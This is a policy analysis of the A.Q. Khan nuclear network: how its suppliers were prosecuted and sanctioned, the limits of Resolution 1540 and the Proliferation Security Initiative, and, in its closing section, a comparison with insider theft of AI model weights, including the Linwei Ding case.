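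It is unclear how much the German court established. The judge said Lerch had known Libya wanted nuclear weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *German guilty of aiding Libya with nukes*. But Arms Control Association's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* reports that the authorities could not show that he had knowingly taken part in Libya's weapons programme. Prosecutors probably lacked the documents and witnesses to do so, and the judge relied on the confession. Trend's *German engineer given jail for nuclear deal with Libya* (2008) reports that one prosecutor also said Lerch had not belonged to Khan's network. This concession helped Lerch because German law allowed up to 15 years for serious offences, including nuclear exports made as part of a group.

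### Malaysia, Turkey and Britain

Malaysia held B.S.A. Tahir, the network's organiser in Dubai, from May 2004 under its Internal Security Act, which allowed detention without trial. It announced his release in June 2008, although Breivik and Toft thought he had been free since 2005. He therefore spent about four years in custody, longer than most of those convicted in court, without a judge ever hearing the evidence. Prosecutors elsewhere made some use of him, and a statement by him is among the court papers in the Institute for Science and International Security's *South African Documents*.

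In Turkey, Güneş Cire, whose company made motor parts for Libya's centrifuges, died in 2004 before an investigation began. Prosecutors investigated another supplier, Selim Alguadis, and two of his employees, who faced up to 20 years in prison, but had won no convictions by early 2007.

Britain convicted one man, Abu Siddiqui, in October 2001 for exports to Khan's laboratory. He received a suspended sentence because the judge accepted that he had not known who Khan was. That is hard to believe, because Siddiqui was a director of the European branch of Tahir's company, and his father had published a memoir the year before about travelling through Africa with Khan. Peter Griffin, a British businessman whom Tahir accused of planning Libya's machine workshop, denied any part in the sales to Libya. British and Emirati investigators closed their inquiries without charging him, and he won damages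 from a London newspaper that had reported he was found guilty in Malaysia.

| Person | Country | Charge | Outcome | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Netherlands | Seeking secret centrifuge details | 4 years (1983), overturned in 1985 | None |
| A.Q. Khan | Pakistan | None | Pardon (2004) | 5 years' house arrest |
| Henk Slebos | Netherlands | Unlicensed exports to Pakistan | 18 months, 6 suspended (2009) | 12 months to serve |
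| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Illegal exports for Libya | 5½ years (2008) | About 22 months |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | Seven counts, Libya and Pakistan | 18 years suspended (2007) | Short, then 3 years' house arrest |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Five counts | 13 years suspended (2008) | Short, before bail |
| Johan Meyer | South Africa | Making centrifuge plant parts | Charges withdrawn (2004) | 6 days |
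| B.S.A. Tahir | Malaysia | None | Released (2008) | About 4 years |
| Selim Alguadis | Turkey | Supplying Libya | No conviction by early 2007 | Not in prison in 2011 |
| Abu Siddiqui | Britain | Unlicensed exports to KRL | Suspended sentence (2001) | None after conviction |
| The three Tinners | Switzerland | Promoting the making of nuclear weapons | Father 2 years suspended; sons 50 and 41 months (2012) | Sons had already served their terms |

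### Why the penalties were light

Some of the trade was legal where it took place. Malaysian police found no law that covered the parts made there. Minty, South Africa's chief non-proliferation official, said in a 2007 statement (*A Minty on illicit international nuclear weapons proliferation network*) that Wisser and Geiges supplied Pakistan from 1986 to 1995. But South Africa's export rules took effect only in 1994, and all of Wisser's counts involving Pakistan date from 1994 and 1995. In 2004 Slebos allegedly tried to buy Russian aluminium tubing for Pakistan and ship it through Switzerland and Dubai. The Dutch warned the Swiss, and the Russian company cancelled the sale. The Dutch could not prosecute Slebos because their law did not cover brokering dual-use goods that never entered the country.

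Where a law did apply, prosecutors usually had to show what the defendant knew. The network's false stories about oil refineries and water plants, which had helped get goods made and shipped, also helped defendants in court. The Alkmaar judges addressed this problem by looking at the employee's position. He was an engineer who knew about earlier licence applications, and the gauges and the chemical had come with written warnings about export controls, so the judges concluded that he must at least have accepted the risk of breaking the law. This reasoning works for breaches of licensing rules, but it does much less to prove that someone meant to help build a bomb, which the heaviest sentences required.

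Intelligence services held much of the best evidence about intent, so a government may have to choose between protecting its sources and holding a trial. The Swiss government destroyed evidence, and South African authorities asked for a closed court. Lerch's first trial collapsed over withheld documents.

Governments also often failed to help one another. Of 15 German requests for assistance in the Lerch case, only those to Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia got a proper response. A prosecutor told the American consulate that the United States and Britain were among those that had answered only partly or not at all, and that South Africa's refusal did the most damage because so much of the evidence was there. A year earlier, Minty had complained to the IAEA's board that countries "ideally placed to provide evidence" had given South Africa little or none. Wisser's plea agreement required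 him to help with further investigations.

Plea bargains resulted mostly from these problems. The German prosecutor said prosecutors had settled because foreign governments would not cooperate. The deals did recover money, but confiscating a smuggler's earnings only cancels his profit, so the trade remains profitable on average if most suppliers are never caught.

Lack of usable evidence probably hindered the prosecutions more than weak laws did. Lerch and Meyer each faced up to 15 years in prison. Longer maximum sentences would not have helped prosecutors who could not get documents from the South African or US governments.

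### The American sanctions of January 2009

On 12 January 2009 the US State Department imposed sanctions on 13 people and three companies for their part in the network. Depending on the legal basis, the sanctions froze the targets' assets in the United States, barred Americans from dealing with them or excluded the targets from US government contracts. The list included Khan, Tahir, Lerch, Wisser, Geiges, Alguadis and Griffin, as well as Meyer's company, Tradefin.

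Sanctions avoided most of the obstacles that had stopped prosecutors. The department did not have to prove its case to a judge first, reveal its sources or get help from Pakistan. It could reach Khan despite his pardon and Tahir after his release. It could also punish people whom other governments had investigated and let go, such as Griffin and the chief executive of the parent company of SCOPE, the Malaysian factory. Malaysian police had concluded that SCOPE's managers knew nothing about centrifuges. The Americans may have had better information, but the public cannot check it.

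The sanctions were a weak and late punishment. Khan was unlikely to want a contract with the US government, and the department believed that the network had stopped operating. The list omitted the Tinners, who had worked for the CIA, and Slebos, whom a Dutch court sentenced later that month. The sanctions probably hurt the businessmen most, since banks and suppliers check such lists.

### Whether the cases deterred anyone

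The early penalties did not deter the people who received them. Slebos carried on after 1986, and one investigator thought he had shipped something to Pakistan about once a week since the early 1990s. In 1998, a German court sentenced Ernst Piffl, who ran the German firm that had ordered Emerson's first inverters, TEAM Industries, to 45 months for exporting centrifuge parts to Pakistan. He revealed at his trial that he was cooperating with German intelligence, yet Khan's people kept ordering from his firm until 2001.

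Exposure worked better than prosecution. After the Dutch government warned Philips and other manufacturers about Slebos in the 1980s, several refused to sell to him, and his lawyer complained that the state was barring him from his profession. He found other suppliers because few people outside the trade knew his name. After 2004, newspapers around the world named Khan's main partners, and there is no public evidence that the group resumed selling centrifuges. Losing Khan, Dubai as a base and their anonymity probably mattered more to them than any court sentence.

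The Institute for Science and International Security's *European Court of Human Rights Rejects Tinners’ Appeal* warns that leniency towards the Tinners weakens the precedent that nuclear smugglers face prosecution. That harm is real, but the Tinners and Meyer gave investigators information that they could hardly have obtained otherwise. Leniency is harder to defend for people who gave little in return.

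Some courts have been much stricter. In 2005 a German court sentenced Rainer Vollmerich to just over seven years for using false documents to send nuclear equipment to Pakistan through South Africa, the longest sentence in any case connected with the network up to 2007. In January 2016 a federal court in Boston sentenced Sihai Cheng, a Chinese businessman, to nine years for helping to send more than 1,000 pressure gauges to Iran's enrichment programme. The gauges came from MKS, the American manufacturer whose gauges Slebos had exported to Pakistan. Cheng had pleaded guilty, as Lerch and Wisser had, so a guilty plea does not always bring a light sentence. In his case, Britain had arrested and extradited him, and American prosecutors had the evidence they needed. They could not reach his Iranian partner, and the United States dropped the charges against him that month as part of a prisoner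 exchange.

Dutch courts have become tougher on export offences too, at least where Russia is concerned. In 2025 an appeal court in The Hague raised one exporter's sentence for breaking sanctions from 18 months to 1,080 days, according to Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025). By comparison, Slebos, who had supplied a nuclear weapons programme for three decades, was given 12 months to serve.

Cheng's case also suggests that the punishment of Khan's partners did not deter new suppliers. He supplied the gauges between 2009 and 2012, after Lerch, Wisser and Geiges had pleaded guilty. A supplier who looked at their cases could reasonably have expected that, if caught, he would lose his profits and spend a year or two in custody. A nine-year sentence like Cheng's might deter suppliers, but only if governments share evidence often enough to make such sentences likely.

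## Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative

Malaysian police found no law against the SCOPE factory's production of centrifuge parts for Libya. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was little help because it restricts what member states may acquire and export, but does not oblige them to criminalise a private engineer's work for a foreign bomb programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group expects its members to control exports, but membership is voluntary, and neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged.

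In 2003 the United States made two proposals to close this gap. One was a Security Council resolution that would oblige every country to pass and enforce such laws. The other was the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), a loose group of governments that would help one another stop suspicious shipments. President George W. Bush announced the PSI on 31 May, and the United States first proposed the resolution that September, according to Albright and Hinderstein. American intelligence already knew a good deal about Khan's network by then, and the scandal that followed his exposure in early 2004 increased support for both measures.

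### What the resolution requires

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to make decisions that bind all UN members. States must comply with the paragraphs in which the Council "decides" something, but those in which it "calls upon" or "invites" them to act are only requests. The table summarises the operative paragraphs in the UN Security Council's *2004 United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004).

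| Paragraph | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States must not support non-state actors that try to get, make, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery | Duty |
| 2 | States must pass and enforce laws forbidding non-state actors to do these things, and forbidding attempts, assistance and financing | Duty |
| 3(a) and (b) | States must account for, secure and physically protect weapons and related materials | Duty |
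| 3(c) | States must police their borders against trafficking and brokering | Duty |
| 3(d) | States must control exports, transit, transshipment and re-export, the financing and transport behind them, and end users, with penalties for violations | Duty |
| 4 | A committee of all Council members will monitor the resolution for up to two years; states should report to it within six months | Committee binding; reports a request |
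| 5 | Existing treaty rights and the IAEA's responsibilities stay as they are | Rule of interpretation |
| 6 and 7 | States should draw up control lists where necessary, and those able to help others should offer to | Request |
| 8 to 10 | States should support the treaties, inform industry and cooperate against trafficking | Request |
| 11 and 12 | The Council will follow the matter and may take further decisions | Statement of intent |

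The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The Council was thinking mainly of terrorists, whom it mentions in paragraph 2 and several times in the preamble. But Khan's customers were governments, and he mostly sold them equipment for enriching uranium. On a plain reading, paragraphs 1 and 2 would cover a smuggler who sold a finished bomb but not one who shipped centrifuge casings to Libya.

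Paragraph 3 fits Khan's trade much better. It applies whoever the buyer is, and it covers drawings because the "related materials" it lists include equipment and technology. Who approved the North Korean sale remains unsettled. If Pakistan's leaders did, Khan may not have been a non-state actor, but Pakistan would still have a duty under paragraph 3 to control its exports.

The resolution's definition of related materials covers only items that appear in treaties, suppliers' arrangements or national control lists. A government could therefore argue that it complies without a catch-all rule for unlisted goods, which made up much of what the network bought. The Council also required "appropriate effective" controls without defining either term.

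### The committee and its figures

The Council has kept renewing the committee that it set up for two years. In November 2022 it unanimously extended the mandate to 30 November 2032, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022). The latest figures come from a United Nations record of a briefing in August 2025 and from Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a note by a research organisation that follows the Council:

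- 185 of the UN's 193 members have sent a first report, and eight have not.
- 157 have named an official as a point of contact.
- 48 have sent voluntary action plans.
- 24 had made a total of 33 requests for assistance.

These figures count documents and officials, and a country can file a report without having an export control law. The committee records each country's actual laws in a table called a matrix, and during 2026 it was updating the matrices for a full review due by December 2027. A count from South-East Asia suggests how far lawmaking trails reporting. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, have passed export control legislation. That leaves nearly half without such a law twenty-two years after the resolution. Malaysia, where SCOPE operated, passed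 its law in 2010.

Passing a law is also a large job for a small government. In April 2026 more than 40 Costa Rican officials and other participants, from nearly 20 ministries and institutions, met to work on a national plan for carrying out the resolution. The committee's experts help with this kind of work. The committee took part in 26 outreach events in 2025 and has published its first technical guide to export controls.

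The committee cannot inspect a country or punish it. Russia wants to keep it that way, and in 2022 it warned against the committee becoming "an invigilator, controller or judge", as Security Council Report's *November 2022 Monthly Forecast* (2022) recounts. The committee's experts need its approval for their proposals, and any one member can block a proposal. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. Russia accused others of trying to stretch the experts' mandate. It is hard to see how attending a regional meeting interferes in anyone's affairs, though Russia's concern about interference would be reasonable if the experts were judging governments. The group also had only six experts for its nine posts in March 2026.

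### Whether the Council could make such a law

Governments normally choose which treaties they join, but in 2004 the 15 members of the Security Council, five of them with a veto, used Resolution 1540 to require the UN's other 176 members to pass criminal laws and run export controls. According to the Acronym Institute, governments and observers objected during the negotiations that the Council was taking on a legislative role. They also asked why the draft left out disarmament obligations and whether it would legitimise the weapons of states that already had them.

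Critics of Resolution 1540 argue that the UN Charter lets the Security Council respond only to a particular crisis, such as an invasion, with measures that end when the crisis does. The resolution names no country, and its duties have no end date. If the Council can impose such duties to prevent nuclear smuggling, critics see little to stop it from writing general law on any subject it calls a threat.

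Defenders reply that the Charter lets the Council decide what threatens peace, and that all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. The Council had also set a precedent in 2001, when it imposed general duties on all states to stop the financing of terrorism. A Chatham House analysis concludes that states must treat any Council resolution as valid unless a body such as the International Court of Justice takes up a case and rules otherwise.

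A treaty would also have taken years to negotiate, and the countries that mattered most could have refused to sign it, as Pakistan had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan held a seat on the Security Council in 2004 and voted for the resolution, which passed unanimously.

The legal reply shows convincingly that states must comply, but it does not make them want to. The drafters tried to reduce resentment by leaving each state to write its own laws and by protecting existing treaty rights in paragraph 5. Albright and Hinderstein still expected resistance from some developing countries that thought such duties should come from treaty negotiations. The 185 reports suggest that few governments reject the resolution openly. It is harder to tell why some have been so slow to legislate, because resentment and a lack of lawyers and customs officers can both cause delay.

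### The Proliferation Security Initiative

On 9 December 2002 the Spanish frigate Navarra stopped a freighter called the So San in the Arabian Sea. According to Ahlström's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2005), the boarding party found sacks of cement hiding 15 North Korean ballistic missiles and 23 containers of nitric acid, which some rocket engines use. Spain handed the ship to the Americans, who let it sail on to Yemen. Yemen had bought the missiles, and no law forbade the sale. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative less than six months later.

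The PSI has no treaty, secretariat or budget of its own. Eleven countries signed up at first, and by June 2018 the number had grown to 105 plus the Holy See, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018). China, which lies between Pakistan and North Korea, is not among them. The participants endorse the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Statement of Interdiction Principles*, which commits them to the following:

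- They will not carry weapons-related cargoes to or from states or groups "of proliferation concern", or let people under their jurisdiction do so.
- They will search suspect ships that fly their own flag, and "seriously consider" letting other countries search them.
- They will stop suspect ships in their own waters and can make a search the condition for entering port.
- They will make suspect aircraft land for inspection or refuse them passage.
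- They will inspect suspect cargo that passes through their ports and airfields on its way elsewhere.

The Proliferation Security Initiative's commitments apply only as far as national and international law already allow, and the countries involved in an operation decide for themselves who is of proliferation concern. These loose terms help explain why so many governments could join, but they also let any participant refuse any request.

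By mid-2005 the PSI's participants had held more than a dozen joint exercises, according to Boese's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* in Arms Control Today. These exercises may be one of the PSI's more useful contributions, because stopping a ship can require a navy, a customs service and several governments' lawyers to agree within hours. The United States also negotiated ship-boarding agreements, which speed up requests to board. By June 2005 it had signed them with Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Panama and Croatia, and it later brought the total to eleven. Panama and Liberia mattered most because they had the largest registries of foreign-owned ships.

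### When a boarding is lawful

A hypothetical shipment shows where the limits lie. A trader in Dubai receives centrifuge motors labelled as pump motors, repacks them and loads them onto a container ship registered in Liberia. American intelligence learns what is in the container.

A port is the easiest place to act because customs officials can rely on their own country's law. If the ship is still in Dubai, they can open the container without raising any question about the law of the sea, and they can keep the cargo if it breaks their export rules.

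Suppose the ship has left and is passing within 12 nautical miles of another country's coast. Under the interdiction principles, a participating coastal state should stop and search it. But the law of the sea gives foreign ships a right of "innocent passage" through these waters, and lawyers disagree about whether passage is still innocent when a ship is carrying ordinary-looking machine parts to a third country. If the ship is due to call at one of the coastal state's ports, officials can avoid the dispute by searching it on arrival.

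A ship on the high seas is normally under the sole authority of the country whose flag it flies. A warship may board a foreign vessel without permission in a few cases, such as piracy, slave trading or a ship with no nationality. Carrying centrifuge parts is not one of these cases, even if the warship's captain has photographs of the cargo. To search a Liberian ship for such parts, the United States must ask Liberia for permission. Under an agreement between the two countries, if Liberia does not answer within two hours, the United States may treat its silence as consent and board the ship. Liberia still has the first claim to decide what happens to the ship, its cargo and its crew.

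If the same ship were registered in Iran or North Korea, its government would refuse permission to board. The Americans could lawfully follow the ship and ask the authorities at its next port to search it, but nobody could search it if it sailed directly to the buyer. If the ship had no valid registration, the Americans could board it, but they would still need a separate legal basis to keep the cargo, as the So San case showed.

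Governments can avoid the flag state by going to the shipping company, as Germany did with the owner of the BBC China. This works only if the owner cooperates, and a smuggler who controls his own ship would not.

### The credit for the BBC China

The Bush administration presented the seizure of the BBC China's cargo as the PSI's great success. In February 2004 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said the PSI had "already proven its worth" by stopping the centrifuge parts. John Bolton, the under-secretary of state for arms control, also repeatedly credited the PSI with the seizure.

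John Wolf, who had been assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation at the time, disagreed. He told Arms Control Today in May 2005 that the operation was "separate" from the PSI and grew out of earlier efforts to track Khan's network. A foreign official familiar with the case told the magazine that it was "in the spirit of PSI, but it was not a PSI operation". On 27 May Rice, by then secretary of state, still called the seizure a PSI success, and wrongly said that the cargo had come from North Korea. Four days later she said only that the PSI had provided a "framework for action". Her spokesman said that other efforts had contributed and that the PSI had been at an early stage. Stephen Rademaker, another assistant secretary, argued that nobody could say whether an interdiction by several participating countries was a PSI operation, and that the question was irrelevant.

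Wolf's account is more convincing. American and British agencies had been watching the network since about 2000, three years before the PSI existed. Officials searched the ship in an Italian port, where they needed no new powers. European governments had also stopped a cargo of aluminium tubes meant for North Korea in April 2003, a month before Bush announced the PSI. The PSI may have helped the United States, Germany and Italy act faster that October, but nobody has published evidence of this.

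Whether the PSI stopped the BBC China matters, despite Rademaker's objection, because the answer affects what governments should fund. If it did, more exercises and boarding agreements would be a good way to stop the next network, but if informants and years of surveillance were responsible, the same effort would be better spent on intelligence.

The PSI's other successes are difficult to assess. Rice said in May 2005 that the United States and ten partners had cooperated on 11 successful operations in nine months, but she gave no details. There is a good reason for secrecy. Albright and Hinderstein report suspicions that early publicity about the BBC China alerted members of Khan's network, some of whom then destroyed evidence. But without details, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 11 operations would have happened without the PSI.

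### The Libyan order under today's rules

Much of the Libyan order would now be illegal in countries where it was once legal or the law was unclear. The United Arab Emirates, for example, passed an export control law in 2007. The table covers the main steps of the order, assuming that each government enforces its laws.

| Step | Illegal now? | Could officials stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Khan supplies drawings and sample machines from Pakistan | Yes | The machines perhaps; discs or e-mails hardly |
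| Tahir arranges the contracts from Dubai | Yes, where the law covers brokering | Only with a tip-off |
| A trader in Singapore sells ordinary aluminium | Only if he knows or suspects its purpose | Unlikely |
| SCOPE exports casings from Malaysia | Yes, without a licence | Only if someone recognises the parts |
| Tradefin builds the piping in South Africa | Yes, and it was then | Only with a tip-off, as before |
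| A Dubai company repacks the goods under false papers | Yes | Yes, if officials know which container to open |
| A bank transfers the Libyan money | Yes, if it knows the purpose | Yes, if a name is on a watch list |
| A ship carries the parts to Libya | Depends on the cargo and the countries involved | In a port, or at sea if the flag state agrees |

The biggest improvement is in Malaysia and Dubai. A Malaysian prosecutor could now charge Tahir and Urs Tinner, who knew what the parts were for, even if the factory's managers believed the parts were for the oil industry. Companies also check more than they did. The delivery company DHL told UN officials in March 2026 that it screens shipments, customers and vendors against UN, American and European sanctions lists. This would catch Khan's known partners, but not a new trading company that isn't on the lists.

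Most of the remaining obstacles come from a lack of information. A new licensing law does not make parts like SCOPE's easier to recognise. Albright and Hinderstein point out that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group told one another when they refused an export, but not when they approved one. A buyer could therefore spread his orders across several countries and get them approved without anyone adding them up.

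In early 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, proposed a treaty with binding export controls for every country. In Albright and Hinderstein's version, governments would report sensitive exports to an organisation, probably the IAEA, that could check them. Smugglers would still lie about parts made specially for centrifuges, but they often buy dual-use goods with a real licence and a false statement about the customer, which leaves a record. An inspector who could compare Turkish, Malaysian and South African records might have seen what no single export office could. Governments have not negotiated such a treaty. Many would be reluctant to give an international agency a list of their industries' customers, and ElBaradei seems to have known how hard the treaty would be to achieve.

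Neither Resolution 1540 nor the PSI would have done much to prevent the other two sales that mattered most. The flights between Pakistan and North Korea probably crossed China, which is outside the PSI, and a government that had approved the flights would not have stopped them. Resolution 1540 obliges states to control the export of bomb designs, but Khan's partners could send the files from a private computer, leaving no shipment to search.

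### The Security Council since 2025

Sanctions give officials another reason to stop goods bound for Iran or North Korea, but the Council's members no longer agree on them. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany completed the "snapback" procedure in the 2015 nuclear agreement, which was supposed to restore the UN's earlier sanctions on Iran. The United States and most Western governments regard the sanctions as back in force. China and Russia say the procedure was invalid and that the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025.

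The dispute spread to the Council's other committees, including the one for Resolution 1540, because members approve the list of committee chairs as a package. The Western powers wanted the list to include the revived committee on Iran, known as the 1737 Committee, but China and Russia would not accept that it existed. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes a compromise proposed by Colombia, in which members would choose the Iran chair separately. The United States, Britain and France conceded this point, but China and Russia still objected because the plan involved a meeting of the disputed committee. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the ten elected members and the five due to join them protested about the delay on 19 August. In their joint statement, published by the Latvian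 Foreign Ministry, they called the delay the longest in the Council's history.

The committee on Resolution 1540 continued its routine work without a chair. Britain, its usual vice-chair, submitted the work programme in February, and the United States gave the annual briefing in March because it held the Security Council's presidency that month. But a president who serves for a month can do little about five missing laws in South-East Asia or three unfilled posts.

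The damage to sanctions monitoring is more serious. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that investigated violations of the sanctions on North Korea. The panel's last report, of about 600 pages, had documented Russia's own violations (Kenyon, 2026, *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*). On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension for the equivalent panel on Iran, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for it (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). A week earlier the IAEA had referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). By October the United States was seeking support for a new multinational body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes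 for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

The panels published the names of companies, ships and brokers, though they could not arrest anyone. Customs officers and banks in countries without large intelligence services could use those names. Losing the panels hurts those countries, where Khan's network found it easiest to work. A group of Western governments can collect similar information, but some countries will trust it less than a UN report.

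Iran has continued to buy abroad. *China Policy Monitor No. 1658* (Eisenman, 2025) reports that in November 2025 American special forces boarded a ship several hundred miles off Sri Lanka, confiscated dual-use components bound from China to Iran, and let the ship continue. The cargo was military, with no known link to enrichment. An anonymous American official said it had been destroyed. Nobody identified the ship, so outsiders cannot tell whether its flag state had agreed to the boarding. The restored UN sanctions, if they are valid, would support the seizure, but they too require the flag state's consent for searches on the high seas. A government that prefers to refuse can now cite China and Russia's position that there are no sanctions to enforce.

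## What the case suggests about the theft of AI model weights

Searching ships could not stop the bomb designs on the network's computers from spreading. AI companies have a similar problem with model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model.

In his early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage uses nuclear security to argue that companies can protect weights even from states. He points out that nobody has destroyed San Francisco or New York with a nuclear weapon, though many people have wanted to, and credits the billions of dollars governments spent guarding warheads. He doesn't discuss Khan, but he mentions Natanz, where Iran ran copies of Khan's centrifuges, as a well-guarded site that Israel and the United States still sabotaged.

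Khan's case complicates the comparison between model weights and warheads. A warhead is a heavy object, and its guards would notice if it disappeared. Khan took information, and FDO still had its drawings after he left. Weights are information too, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Brundage replies that weights are unusually easy to guard because the file is enormous and hardly anyone needs to handle it directly.

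### Why weights are worth stealing

A developer turns a great deal of computing time, prepared data and research into a single file, the model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, said that weights "uniquely represent the result of many different costly and challenging prerequisites", a passage quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). RAND added that in some cases a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. A thief can also retrain the stolen model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but does not get the code, data and staff that the developer has for training the next one. *Certified Safe* (2024) therefore overstates the case when it calls having the weights "functionally equivalent" to having trained the model, but without spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

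### Insiders at AI companies

Khan's employer gave him secret documents as part of his job. The best-documented case at an AI company also involved an employee with legitimate access. According to the US Department of Justice, Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centres and let him see confidential information about them. When it expanded the charges, the department said he had copied more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models, and some contained chip designs. Nothing in the charges suggests that he took weights.

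Ding started copying while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In 2023 he founded his own company in China to train large models, and he applied to a Chinese government talent programme, Business Today (2026) reported.

Google did not notice the copying for a year. According to the original indictment, it detected another upload in December 2023 and accepted Ding's signed assurance that he had deleted the material. It found the earlier uploads only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. The Dutch made a similar mistake in 1975 when they moved Khan off the centrifuge project without finding out what he had already taken. They then missed Frits Veerman's warnings, whereas Google acted within weeks of its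 first clue.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The judge thought the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

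The case ended much like those against Khan's suppliers. Prosecutors could prove that rules were broken but not the larger purpose, and the sentence was almost exactly the 12 months that Henk Slebos had to serve. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding in October. The United States had also sanctioned Khan's partners in 2009. *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex) reports that Ding is appealing.

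Ding's lawyer told the jury in closing argument that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). If so, Google lost control of its secrets without any rival gaining much. A buyer would still have had to make the chips and build the data centre, so the files were more like Khan's drawings than model weights are.

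Other cases have not reached a verdict. The US Department of Justice has charged three engineers over hundreds of files that two of them allegedly moved out of Google through an outside communications platform. In autumn 2026 prosecutors accused Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September, and police arrested him less than two weeks later. Prosecutors also say he photographed confidential files and uploaded others to Dropbox, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. They say a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). His lawyers say he had bought tickets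 to Saudi Arabia for his paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged bugging and always meant to return.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports no publicly confirmed theft of weights from an AI company as of December 2025. The cases from 2026don't change that, as far as prosecutors have described them. This is only mildly reassuring. American intelligence took more than two years to notice what Pakistan was doing with Khan's designs, even though it had orders for centrifuge parts as evidence. Somebody running a stolen model would leave fewer traces, and a company that discovered a theft might not disclose it.

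Foreign companies can also copy a model's abilities without its weights, through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In September 2026 three American agencies said that six Chinese firms had done this on a large scale to leading American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Pakistan had no such option, because buying enriched uranium would not have shown it how to build a centrifuge. Brundage thinks that people overstate what distillation can achieve and that some attackers will still want the weights. But if a company can get most of a model's abilities through distillation, it has less reason to risk stealing the weights.

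### From a copy to a working model

The largest difference from Khan's case is what the thief has to do after making the copy. Brundage uses a model with a trillion weights as a cautious example. At two bytes per weight, it fills 2 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 15 of them could hold the model. Two standard servers contain 16, which would leave some room for the calculations. The table compares this hardware with the enrichment plant Libya ordered.

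| | Libya's centrifuge plant | A model with a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief copies | Drawings and instructions that fit on two compact discs | A file of about 2 terabytes |
| Equipment needed | 10,000 centrifuges with about a million parts | About 16 advanced chips for one copy |
| Supplies | Up to 57 tonnes of natural uranium a year, converted to gas | Electricity |
| Time before the theft pays off | About ten years in Pakistan's case | Probably days or weeks |

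The thief would still need software to run the model and engineers who understand it. A model built for Google's chips, for example, would have to be adapted to run on Nvidia's. But no one would have to rediscover how the developers chose the training data or why an earlier version failed, because the weights contain the results of that work. Khan's drawings left out the designers' reasons, and he was still writing to former colleagues for help in 1977.

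Pakistan, Iran and North Korea learned to build centrifuges from the network's designs and samples, and Iran went on to develop better machines of its own. Stolen weights would show a thief much less about how to train a better model. For that, the thief would want algorithmic insights, the methods that make training cheaper or more effective. Brundage thinks it would cost too much to protect most of these insights, because a researcher can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. In the 1950s, Gernot Zippe likewise rebuilt a Soviet centrifuge in Virginia from memory.

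Weights also go out of date much faster than centrifuge designs. Iran was still installing centrifuges based on a 1970s design in 2007, whereas Brundage wrote in early 2025 that no leading AI company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A country that relied on theft to stay at the front would therefore have to keep stealing. But an old model that can help someone break into a power grid can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

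### Chips, smugglers and rented computers

Pakistan spent years searching for parts, which gave governments time to notice and obstruct the effort. Governments might have a similar chance with stolen AI models, which are useless without chips to run them. Brundage calls computing hardware "relatively governable" and notes that most of it is used to run models rather than train them.

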